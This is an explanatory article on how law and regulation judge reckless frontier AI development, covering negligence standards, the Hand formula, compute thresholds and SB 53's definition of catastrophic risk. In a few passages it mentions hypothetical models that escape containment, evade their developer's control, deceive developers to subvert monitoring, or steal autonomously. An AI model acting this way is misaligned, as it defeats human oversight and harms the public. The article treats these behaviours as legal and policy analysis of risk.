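# How regulators and AI companies decide in advance which development conduct is reckless

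## Negligence, recklessness and the two kinds of error

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A handful of companies build them, and their abilities are growing quickly. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan (2026) writes that these models have arguably overtaken all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Governments and the companies themselves now try to decide in advance which ways of building and releasing such models are too dangerous. Lawyers call this an ex ante judgement, meaning one made before any harm occurs and based on what people knew, or could have known, at the time. An ex post judgement is made after the harm.

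Four kinds of standard are used to separate reckless AI development from acceptable development. Some laws attach duties to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Companies publish safety frameworks with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company commits to add safeguards or stop. Other rules set conditions that a developer must meet before it trains or releases a model. The ordinary law of negligence and recklessness also applies to AI developers, as it does to everyone else.

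A company about to start a training run or release a finished model needs to know whether a court will later call that decision reckless. Past cases offer little guidance. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, found few if any cases about companies that develop general-purpose models, and the first large batch of suits over such models has only recently reached the courts. A claim can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment, and the parties settle most viable claims before a judge rules.

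### What the liability standards require

Tort law is the civil law under which injured people sue for compensation. Each American state has its own version. The usual reference is the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, scholars and practitioners. Courts do not have to follow the Restatement, but many do.

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. Section 3 of the Restatement (reprinted in *Breach of Duty*, a chapter in an H2O online casebook) lists the main factors: the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of taking precautions. A court applies this test after the accident, but judges the defendant's conduct by what was foreseeable beforehand. Negligence requires no state of mind beyond the will to act (Henderson and Twerski, *Intent and Recklessness in Tort*, 2001), so a developer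 may be negligent because it never asked whether its model could write a computer worm.

Gross negligence is the same failure in a much higher degree. In *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949), which involved a passenger in a truck that skidded, the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, had to distinguish gross from ordinary negligence because Vermont law let guest passengers recover only for gross or wilful negligence. The court said that grossly negligent conduct imposes higher risks. A later railway case cites the Second Circuit's *Conway v. O'Brien* (1940) for the view that negligence is gross when the precaution would have cost much less than its expected benefit. Neither definition requires the defendant to have seen the danger.

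Under section 2 of the Restatement, recklessness requires two things beyond negligence. The person must know of the risk, or know facts that would make it obvious to anyone else in that position. The burden of the precaution they omitted must also be so slight compared with the risk that the omission shows indifference.

American criminal law has its own definition of recklessness, in section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, a model statute that many states have borrowed from. A person acts recklessly when he or she "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" and doing so is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave. The Code's definition of negligence also requires a substantial and unjustifiable risk and a gross deviation, and differs only in that the negligent person "should be aware" of the risk and is not. Criminal negligence is therefore close to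 what tort lawyers call gross negligence.

An example from van der Merwe and colleagues shows how the standards differ. Researchers testing a new model prompt it to create a sophisticated computer worm, which exploits a weakness in the company's containment, escapes and damages millions of machines. If reasonable engineers would have found the weakness, the company was negligent. If an engineer had reported the weakness the week before, the repair would have taken an afternoon, and a manager read the report but ordered the test to go ahead, that decision was reckless under either definition. The case is harder if the manager read the report without understanding what it meant. The decision can still be reckless under the Restatement, because the known facts made the risk obvious. Under the *Model Penal Code*, it is reckless only if a jury infers that the manager did see the risk and ignored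 it.

Lawyers also disagree about whether recklessness requires that harm be likely. California's jury instruction for elder-abuse cases, reproduced in Justia's *CACI No. 3113. "Recklessness" Explained* (2003), comes with a case-law definition of recklessness as deliberate disregard of a "high degree of probability" of injury. Under the Restatement's commentary, the chance of injury must usually be especially high, but this is not a rigid requirement. The disagreement matters for AI because the worst outcomes are improbable on any single occasion. Most people would consider an aviation regulator reckless if it stopped inspecting passenger planes, even though nearly every flight would still land safely. The Restatement's wording covers that case much better than California's. Courts are unlikely to settle the point soon. Rapp writes in *The Wreckage of Recklessness* that they have failed to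 define the concept precisely for two hundred years, and *Recklessness in Tort* (2024) explains that recklessness is not a tort in its own right and appears mostly in cases that fall between the established categories.

Strict liability makes people pay for harm they cause whether or not they were careless. Courts apply it to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in a populated area. Van der Merwe and colleagues list what courts weigh before adding an activity: the size of the risk, how far reasonable care can reduce it, how unusual the activity is, and its value to society (the Restatement (Third) has dropped social value). They think frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, since few firms do it and the risks may prove unusually large, but they note that courts are reluctant to lengthen the list. Where strict liability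 applies, a developer is liable for the harm a release causes without anyone having to decide whether the release was careless.

### The Hand formula

The best-known attempt to define reasonable care precisely came from a harbour accident. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C*, loaded with flour, was moored at a Manhattan pier with five other barges outside her. A tug's crew adjusted the lines badly, the barges drifted off, and a tanker's propeller broke a hole in the *Anna C*. Nearby tugs with pumps could have kept her afloat, but her attendant had gone ashore twenty-one hours earlier, nobody on board saw the leak, and she sank. In *United States et al. v. Carroll Towing Co., Inc., et al* (1947), Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit had to decide whether the barge's owner should bear part of the loss for leaving her unattended.

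Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability P that the barge would break away, the gravity L of the injury if she did, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is liable for omitting a precaution when

B < P × L

Hand held that it was fair to require an attendant on board during daylight working hours, since the wartime waterfront was crowded and barges were constantly moving in and out. The owner had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

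Many precautions only reduce the chance of harm, so their cost should be compared with the expected loss they prevent. For example, a safeguard might cost an AI developer $20 million and halve a 0.1% chance of a $100 billion loss. It would reduce the expected loss from $100 million to $50 million, a saving greater than its cost, so leaving it out would be negligent. If the initial chance were 0.01%, the same safeguard would save only $5 million in expectation, and leaving it out would be reasonable. Leaving it out becomes negligent once the initial chance exceeds 0.04%, or one in 2,500.

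Nobody has measured a probability of that kind for any AI model. Showing with 95% confidence that the chance of catastrophe per release is below 0.04% would require about 7,500 consecutive comparable releases without a catastrophe. No company will make that many, and each new model differs from the one before in the respects that matter, so a clean record proves less than it seems to. In *The Sells* (1937), the Second Circuit likewise observed that a vessel's month of lying safely at her berth before the accident did not alone measure the probability that she would break loose. Because another berth would have cost so little, even a slight probability was enough to make leaving her there a fault.

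Hand himself came to doubt the arithmetic. Two years after the barge case, he wrote in *Moisan v. Loftus* that only one of the three quantities, the care required, could ever be estimated in numbers, and often not even that. He said statistics for the probability "never are" available, and he called attempts at calculation "illusory", useful only for directing attention to whichever factor might decide the case. In *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, Wright counts only eleven opinions in Hand's five decades on the bench that mention the test, and argues that Hand never truly applied it. He also argues that courts seldom mention it and instead rely on standards of justice based on the parties' rights and their relationship to each other.

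For AI, the burden of taking precautions can be as hard to estimate as the probability of harm. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* observes that a developer cannot check a neural network line by line, as a programmer checks ordinary code, so a court has little basis for saying what a reasonable developer would have done. Courts are then tempted to reason backwards from the accident, and psychologists have found that people who know an outcome overestimate how foreseeable it was. Htin proposes replacing the open question of what is reasonable with processes that a court can verify, such as compliance with a recognised risk-management standard. Htin also proposes collecting reports of AI failures in a central database, which would provide some data for estimating the probability of harm.

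The formula is still useful when the precaution is cheap. If the safeguard in the example cost $200,000 instead of $20 million, its expected savings would be 250 times its cost at a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and 25 times its cost at 0.01%. Two experts who disagree tenfold about the probability would agree that the developer should buy it. The Restatement's definition of recklessness works well in such cases because it requires a gross imbalance between burden and risk, which can remain even when the estimate of the risk is far off. Neither the formula nor the definition can settle in advance the close cases, in which the safeguard is costly and the danger is uncertain.

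### Rules, standards and proxies

"Reasonable care" is a legal standard, which means a court decides what it requires after people have acted, whereas a legislature sets the content of a rule beforehand. "Drive at a safe speed" is a standard, and a limit of 65 miles an hour is a rule. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treated the choice between them as a question of when someone works out what the law should require. The legislature does that work once for a rule, and it takes considerable effort. A standard takes little effort to enact, but everyone subject to it has to predict what a court would decide, and courts have to work out what it requires case by case. Rules are therefore worth the effort when the same situation comes up often. They also tend to steer behaviour better, since people can find out more easily what a rule requires.

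If frequency were the only consideration, standards would suit frontier AI better than detailed rules, because few companies develop it, they make few large training runs, and no two runs are alike. But courts work out what a standard requires through lawsuits, which can begin only after someone has been harmed. If the first harm is the loss of a city's power supply, the court's clarification will come too late to be of much use.

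Liability also becomes a weaker deterrent as the possible loss grows because, as Van der Merwe and colleagues point out, a company can pay no more than it owns. If the developer in the earlier example has $20 billion in assets, the $20 million safeguard still saves society an expected $50 million, but it saves the developer only $10 million, because the creditors of a bankrupt company absorb the remaining losses. A purely self-interested developer would skip the safeguard.

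Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the best of the available liability regimes, but he also objects that society relies on developers to discover what their models can do, and the prospect of being sued discourages them from looking. He thinks no change in the liability rules can adequately fix this. Recklessness, as defined above, depends on what the defendant knew, so an alarming test result can turn a case of negligence into one of recklessness, and a developer can avoid creating that evidence by not running the test. A developer that should have tested can still be liable for negligence, but the plaintiff then has to prove what the test would have shown. Ramakrishnan concludes that government bodies or neutral experts should have the power to check, before any harm occurs, that developers are investigating the risks properly.

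Rules also have weaknesses. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect regulators to lag behind the technology, to know less than the companies they oversee, and to be easier for those companies to influence than many separate courts would be. A developer that follows the rules can still be found negligent. Courts usually treat a breach of a safety regulation as strong evidence of negligence, but they treat compliance as only the minimum required.

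A rule must also refer to something that a developer and an inspector can both check before any harm occurs. Before training starts, engineers cannot calculate the chance that the finished model will help someone attack a hospital network, but they can estimate fairly closely how many arithmetic operations the run will use, because the company has to secure the chips. Lawmakers therefore use compute as a proxy for danger, hoping that the two rise together. A compute threshold can still cover a safe model and miss a dangerous one, just as a speed limit applies to a careful driver on an empty motorway and allows someone to do 60 in fog.

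### False negatives, false positives and the cut-off

A false negative is dangerous conduct that a rule treats as acceptable, like that of the driver in the fog. A false positive is acceptable conduct that a rule treats as dangerous. With the same evidence, tightening a rule reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and loosening it does the reverse, so reducing both at once requires better evidence.

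How strict the rule should be depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability that a given training run or release is dangerous, C_FP the cost of restricting one that was harmless, and C_FN the cost of allowing one that was dangerous. A regulator who restricts is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of restricting is (1 − p) × C_FP. A regulator who allows is wrong with probability p, at an expected cost of p × C_FN. Restricting is the cheaper choice when p × C_FN exceeds (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to

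p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed danger is 49 times as bad as a needless restriction, the cut-off for restricting conduct is a 1/50, or 2%, probability of danger. If the two errors were equally bad, it would be 50%.

This is the Hand formula in another form. Suppose that a restriction imposes a burden B whether or not the danger is real, and prevents a loss L if the danger is real. A false positive then wastes B, and a false negative causes a net loss of L − B, because the burden of restricting was avoided. Substituting these values into the cut-off gives B/L, the probability at which the two sides of Hand's formula are equal.

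A regulator can set a cut-off correctly and still be wrong about most of the projects it restricts. If each project has a 2% chance of being dangerous, restricting all of them will mean restricting about 49 harmless projects for every dangerous one. That record would look bad, but it wouldn't show whether the cut-off was in the right place. That depends on the total harm from restricting harmless projects compared with the total harm from allowing dangerous ones.

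People who disagree about an AI rule may be disagreeing about p or about how bad each kind of error is. Testing can narrow a dispute about p, but not one about how to weigh a delayed medicine against a cyberattack. Someone who thinks a missed danger is only four times as bad as a needless restriction will want a cut-off of 20%, and someone who thinks it is 999 times as bad will want 0.1%, even if they agree on every fact about the model. The derivation assumes that a restriction prevents the harm. If a rival would build the same model anyway half the time, restricting prevents half as much harm and the cut-off doubles, from 2% to 4%.

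The relative seriousness of the two errors changes again when the question is whether to punish. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the formula gives a threshold for conviction of 10/11, or about 91%. A regulator can have good reason to hold back a release at a 2% chance of danger but no reason to call the developer reckless for proposing it.

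Lighter duties justify lower cut-offs. If a duty to file a safety report costs a hundredth as much as a ban and prevents a tenth as much harm, its cut-off is a tenth of the ban's. If a ban is justified at a 2% chance of danger, the reporting duty is justified at 0.2%, so it can reasonably cover many models whose risk is too low to justify a ban.

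## Training compute as a trigger for regulation

Most frontier AI laws impose extra duties on developers whose models used more than a certain amount of compute in training. The threshold works like the weight above which a lorry driver needs a special licence. Developers may exceed it, and they break the law only if they neglect the duties that follow.

### How to count operations

An operation is a single addition or multiplication. A language model consists of parameters, which are adjustable numbers, and it learns from tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token the model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. The training software then works backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. If N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, the total compute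 C is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The rule became standard through *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), whose lead author, Jared Kaplan, is now Anthropic's chief science officer.

Meta published the parameter and token counts for its Llama 3.1 models of July 2024. The largest has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is nearly four times the 10^25 threshold in the European Union's AI Act. The 70-billion-parameter version was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the European threshold. Both models are well below the 10^26 threshold in the American laws.

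Estimating compute takes more care with newer models. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, and only those count in the formula. The Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token, so training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Using all 671 billion in the formula would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above the European threshold. Reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, also takes more compute per token because the model must generate the text before learning from it.

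A developer can also calculate a training run's compute from the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. An Nvidia H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 25,000 of them would reach 10^26 operations in just under four months. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $140 million.

### The lines and the tiers

A training compute threshold of 10^26 operations entered American policy in October 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers to report on models above it. Outside estimates put GPT-4, one of the strongest models of the time, at about 2 × 10^25, so the order was aimed at the next generation. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but state legislators kept the threshold. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model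 as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold, as does the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte that would create federal oversight. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's and New York's.

The threshold in the EU's AI Act is ten times lower. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which put it in the class of models with systemic risk. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether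 to accept the argument. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, based on criteria that include its benchmark results and number of users.

Under both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, a model's training compute includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other significant modification. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations on a base model and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the finished model is covered. Without this rule, a company could stay under the threshold by dividing its training into stages. The European Act's recitals, unlike the American definitions, also mention synthetic data generation, in which one model uses compute to write training material for another.

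Most of these laws then narrow their heavier duties by company size.

| Law or bill | Compute line | Size test for heavier duties | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Published safety framework |
| RAISE Act (New York), as amended | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Similar to California's |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | 10^26 | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Safety framework and yearly audit |
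| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | 10^26 | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | Risk assessment and mitigation |

In California, a developer that meets only the compute test has to produce little more than a high-level transparency report, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. Duties under the FRONTIER Act accumulate, so a very large developer also has to meet the requirements of every lower tier, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office.

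The leading laboratories will easily meet the spending tests. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that pays for serving customers, which the bill excludes from development spending, but only the three-year total matters.

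The revenue tests are easier to escape. Suppose a laboratory raises $5 billion from investors, spends it all on training and sells nothing. Because it has no revenue, it is not a large developer under California's law or under the FRONTIER Act, which requires both the revenue and the spending. It would not have to publish a safety framework, even if its model were as capable as any of its competitors'.

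### Capable models below the line

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic has since clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. This rules out the easiest way to reconcile the disclosure with the laws, which would be to assume that Kaplan counted only the first stage of training.

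Anthropic probably remains covered. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of unreleased and undocumented models, points out that the statement is consistent with the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. Training one such model makes a company a frontier developer, and Anthropic's revenue would make it a large frontier developer.

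Many of the duties in SB 53 apply only to a company's frontier models. The company's safety framework must cover these models, and it must publish a transparency report when it releases a new one and report serious incidents involving them. For other models, the law only encourages incident reports. A Claude model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would therefore be exempt from all three requirements, even if it outperformed every model that was above the compute threshold a year earlier. Anthropic may publish the same information anyway. SB 53 would not apply at all to a company whose models were all trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, whatever its revenue.

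Better training methods are the main reason this can happen. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates their contribution by combining a capability index with data on the compute each model used, then statistically separating the gains from compute from those due to better software. Published estimates vary widely. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* cites a doubling of algorithmic efficiency every 16 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) puts the gain at about sixfold a year. Two years after a model needed 10^26 operations, a developer could match it with about 3.5 × 10^25 at the slower rate. At the faster rate, it would take about 2.8 × 10^24, less than half of what Meta used to train the smaller Llama model. If outsiders have been overestimating the compute behind recent models, even the faster rate may be too low, because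 they will have credited compute with some of the gains from better methods.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, takes even less compute. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned several existing models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with the help of its R1 model. The version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. The same base model scored only 47% when DeepSeek instead applied large-scale reinforcement learning to it directly. Even if every example had been 10,000 tokens long, one pass through them would have taken only about 1.5 × 10^21 operations. Alibaba had used about 3.5 × 10^24 to train the base model, so the total was still under the European threshold. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, covered models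 distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million.

None of the totals include compute used when a model runs. A reasoning model can write many pages of working before it answers, and a user can run a thousand attempts and keep the best, so what a model can do depends partly on how much compute its user is willing to use. A law based only on training compute will tend to miss the models that gain most from long or repeated runs.

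backslashN thinks the disclosure is especially bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. If a cluster too small for inspectors to watch can train a frontier model, a secret project becomes easier. Nesov is less alarmed. He guesses that Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods developed since are about three times as efficient, so an equivalent model would still take about 10^26. On those guesses the most dangerous capabilities would remain at about the American line for now, though not for long at either published rate of progress.

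### Harmless models above the line, and a threshold that can only rise

A large training run doesn't guarantee a capable model. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 137 on Anthropic's internal capability index, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 149. GPT-4.5 had done better in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text, but o3 overtook it through reinforcement learning.

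More developers will also cross a fixed threshold as chips improve and investment grows. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, calls this scope creep. It would be a concern if the newly covered developers were harmless. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, makes that complaint about a federal bill drafted by Anthropic, which sets the threshold at 10^25 operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he thinks some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually cover much smaller start-ups. On 30 November he put leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).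 Kaplan's disclosure came four days later. If some models that advanced the frontier took less than 10^26 operations, then the proposed threshold is much closer to the frontier than Sacks supposed, though his point about start-ups doesn't require a hundredfold gap.

A legislature that wants to cover only the few most advanced developers has to keep raising its compute threshold, because the frontier moves up and more companies can afford any given amount of compute. If it wants to cover every model above a certain level of danger, it has to keep lowering the threshold, because the same abilities take less compute each year. Better defences may make those abilities less dangerous over time, which would be a reason to lower it more slowly. SB 53 takes the first approach, with definitions meant to track the frontier. The legislature that passed it acknowledged in its findings that models from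 smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

The FRONTIER Act reflects the second view but allows thresholds to move only upward, which fits the first. The bill directs a new Under Secretary of Commerce to set the threshold where it will best cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". But the Under Secretary may only increase the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, and must review them at least every two years to decide whether an increase is warranted. If the evidence showed that dangerous models now took 5 × 10^25 operations to train, the Under Secretary could publish that finding but could not lower the compute threshold.

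The clause guards against false positives. It lets the regulator release harmless developers from duties as training runs of 10^26 operations become common, and it stops the regulator from extending its own authority to companies that Congress never meant to cover. Covering dangerous models below the threshold would take a new Act of Congress. States could not easily fill the gap, because the bill would bar them from imposing new duties on AI developers in the areas it covers, such as transparency about catastrophic risk. There is a case for that caution when the duty is expensive, as continuing outside assessment is. The case is weaker for the lowest tier, where a false positive mainly results in an unnecessary report, which is a less serious error than missing a dangerous model.

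California and the EU can both raise or lower their thresholds. The European Commission can amend its threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The California Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the state's definitions every year, but only the legislature can make them. The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. It stopped accepting public comments on 1 June 2026, six months before Kaplan published Anthropic's figures.

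### Compute as a first filter, and the alternatives

Supporters of compute triggers mostly accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), argue that it should serve as an initial filter to select models for closer examination, and should not by itself determine which safeguards a model needs. Developers know in advance how much compute a training run will use, and outsiders can partly check the figure against chip purchases and electricity use. A compute threshold also tends to spare the developers least able to afford compliance, since the cost of a report is small compared with that of a very large training run.

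California's criteria for revising its definitions include the same qualities. The department has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether others can verify the result. Compute does well on the first two criteria but less well on the third. For example, Nesov had estimated that Anthropic's Opus 4 models were trained with about 3 × 10^26 operations, but he now thinks several of them were below 10^26. A regulator with access to company records would estimate compute more accurately than an outsider working from prices and chip counts, but the regulator would need to be given that access.

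Like a cancer screening test, a first filter should also miss very little, because a second examination can clear false alarms but nobody examines the cases it missed. The European rules come closer to this. They set a low threshold, let developers contest the result, and let regulators designate models below the threshold. The American threshold is higher, and there is no second stage for individual models. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy, but its threshold is above most of the year's Claude models, so much of that evidence depends on voluntary disclosure. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would cover training runs that cost about $14 million at the prices used earlier. That seems reasonable if the newly covered developers only have to publish a transparency report, but much less so if they have to undergo audits.

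Another option is to regulate companies rather than individual models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), with spending on AI research and development as a possible trigger. A company-wide duty would cover all of a company's models, including the Claude models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and adopting a more efficient training method would not exempt the company. The duty could still miss a small firm with a powerful distilled model. The FRONTIER Act's spending tiers resemble the proposal, but they apply only to companies that have already crossed the compute threshold, so they miss the same companies the threshold does.

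Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that laboratories pace themselves using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. They would set common limits that no laboratory would cross until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached some milestone. Loss tracks ability more closely than compute does, because a more efficient training method lowers the loss. But it doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning. Radar Digital reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models, versions 3.5 to 3.7, had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. Kaplan warns that a limit on loss alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks. Companies also measure loss on different texts, so their figures cannot be compared directly.

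Kaplan would rather combine measurements of the finished system's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much of the work of developing new AI it does. Independent evaluators would have access to the laboratories' internal processes. These measurements are closer to the danger that legislators care about, but a developer would have to train the model to find out whether the rules for training it applied, and a small company would have to pay for the tests to learn that it was exempt. Regulators could still use compute to decide which companies have to run the tests.

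California may stop using a trigger for its lightest duties. In November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* announced recommendations that include state baseline standards for all AI companies. Taken literally, that would hold a start-up fine-tuning a small model to the same baseline as Anthropic. The baseline would have to be light enough for the start-up to meet, and the state would still need a test for deciding which companies have additional duties.

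## Catastrophic risk and self-written safety rules in state law

California, New York and Illinois impose duties concerning "catastrophic risk" on developers that cross the compute threshold, and they define the term in almost identical words. California enacted the definition first, in SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The states require each frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million to write, publish and follow its own safety rules, rather than deciding themselves how much catastrophic risk is too much.

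### What counts as a catastrophic risk

In the enacted text of SB 53, which AGORA reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's handling of a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. It must also arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

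- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

"Foreseeable" is borrowed from negligence law, so it excludes dangers nobody could have anticipated but covers those a developer failed to think about. "Material" is harder to apply, because the law doesn't define it or specify a probability. A 1-in-10,000 chance that a model will help someone start a pandemic might be immaterial if the word refers only to likelihood, but is plainly material if the number of deaths also counts. Including severity makes more sense in a law about rare disasters, but a developer could argue for likelihood alone.

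The definition covers a model's development, storage and use as well as its release, so a model can pose a catastrophic risk while it is still on the company's own computers. The model only has to contribute materially to the harm. If terrorists release a nerve agent that a model helped them make, the harm still counts, even though the terrorists chose to cause it.

To meet the casualty threshold, an incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Property includes intangible property, which could cover data, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count. It is less clear whether lost income counts. If an attack grounded several airlines for a week and cost them $3 billion in ticket sales without destroying anything, lawyers could dispute whether anyone had lost property.

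The words "single incident" exclude harm that accumulates across separate incidents. Suppose a model acting alone steals $100,000 from each of 20,000 small businesses over a year. The losses total $2 billion, but they count only if a court treats the whole campaign as one incident.

The list of behaviours also excludes mass unemployment, political disinformation and help with conventional explosives. The requirement that a cyberattack have no meaningful human oversight creates the largest gap. If criminals direct a model step by step as it shuts down a power grid, and 100 people die, the attack has human oversight. The model also gives no help with a listed weapon and does what its users want. On a plain reading, the risk of such an attack is therefore not a catastrophic risk, though the risk of the same attack by a model acting alone would be.

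The drafters were trying to isolate what is new about AI. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill written shortly before it passed, stresses that frontier models, unlike earlier technologies, can act with little or no human prompting. But it also describes how models let people mount large cyberattacks that they would otherwise lack the skill for, and the bill's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't cover those attacks if the people stay in control of the model.

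The exclusion for publicly accessible information follows similar reasoning. The working group that advised the governor recommended focusing on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what search engines and other technologies already pose. A model therefore creates no catastrophic risk by repeating a textbook passage on anthrax, but it probably does by working out why a particular user's culture keeps dying, since no textbook offers that. The information must also be available from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer cannot excuse its own model's output by showing that a rival's model provides the same information.

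The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which covers most military and intelligence uses. The final exclusion is for harm that a model causes in combination with other software without contributing materially. It changes little because the definition already requires a material contribution.

### What developers have to write, publish and report

SB 53 calls the self-written rules a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased models. The law does not specify where a threshold should be or what should happen when a model reaches it. One company could set its threshold at helping a trained biologist reproduce a known virus, and another at helping a novice design a new one. Both would satisfy the law, though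 the second company would release many models that the first would hold back.

A developer that breaks its published framework violates state law. Making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or about compliance with the framework, is a separate violation unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. That exception doesn't cover breaking the framework, so a company that honestly misreads its own rules can still violate the law by breaking them, even if the exception protects its statements about compliance.

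Developers can change their frameworks whenever they like, but they must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. On its face, this allows a company to loosen a threshold, release a model under the looser rule and publish the change a few weeks later. Some information would come out sooner, because a large developer's transparency report on a new model must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators.

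The framework must describe how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal deployment (use of a model inside the company that built it), including the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. The developer must also send summaries of any such assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. These summaries are confidential. An earlier version of the bill would have made the internal risk assessments public, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

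Under SB 53, developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, and have 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents the law covers involve harm that has already happened. The theft of a frontier model's weights, its trained parameters, counts only if it results in death or injury, even if the thieves are foreign spies. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The developer must report this even if no one is harmed, but only if it happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

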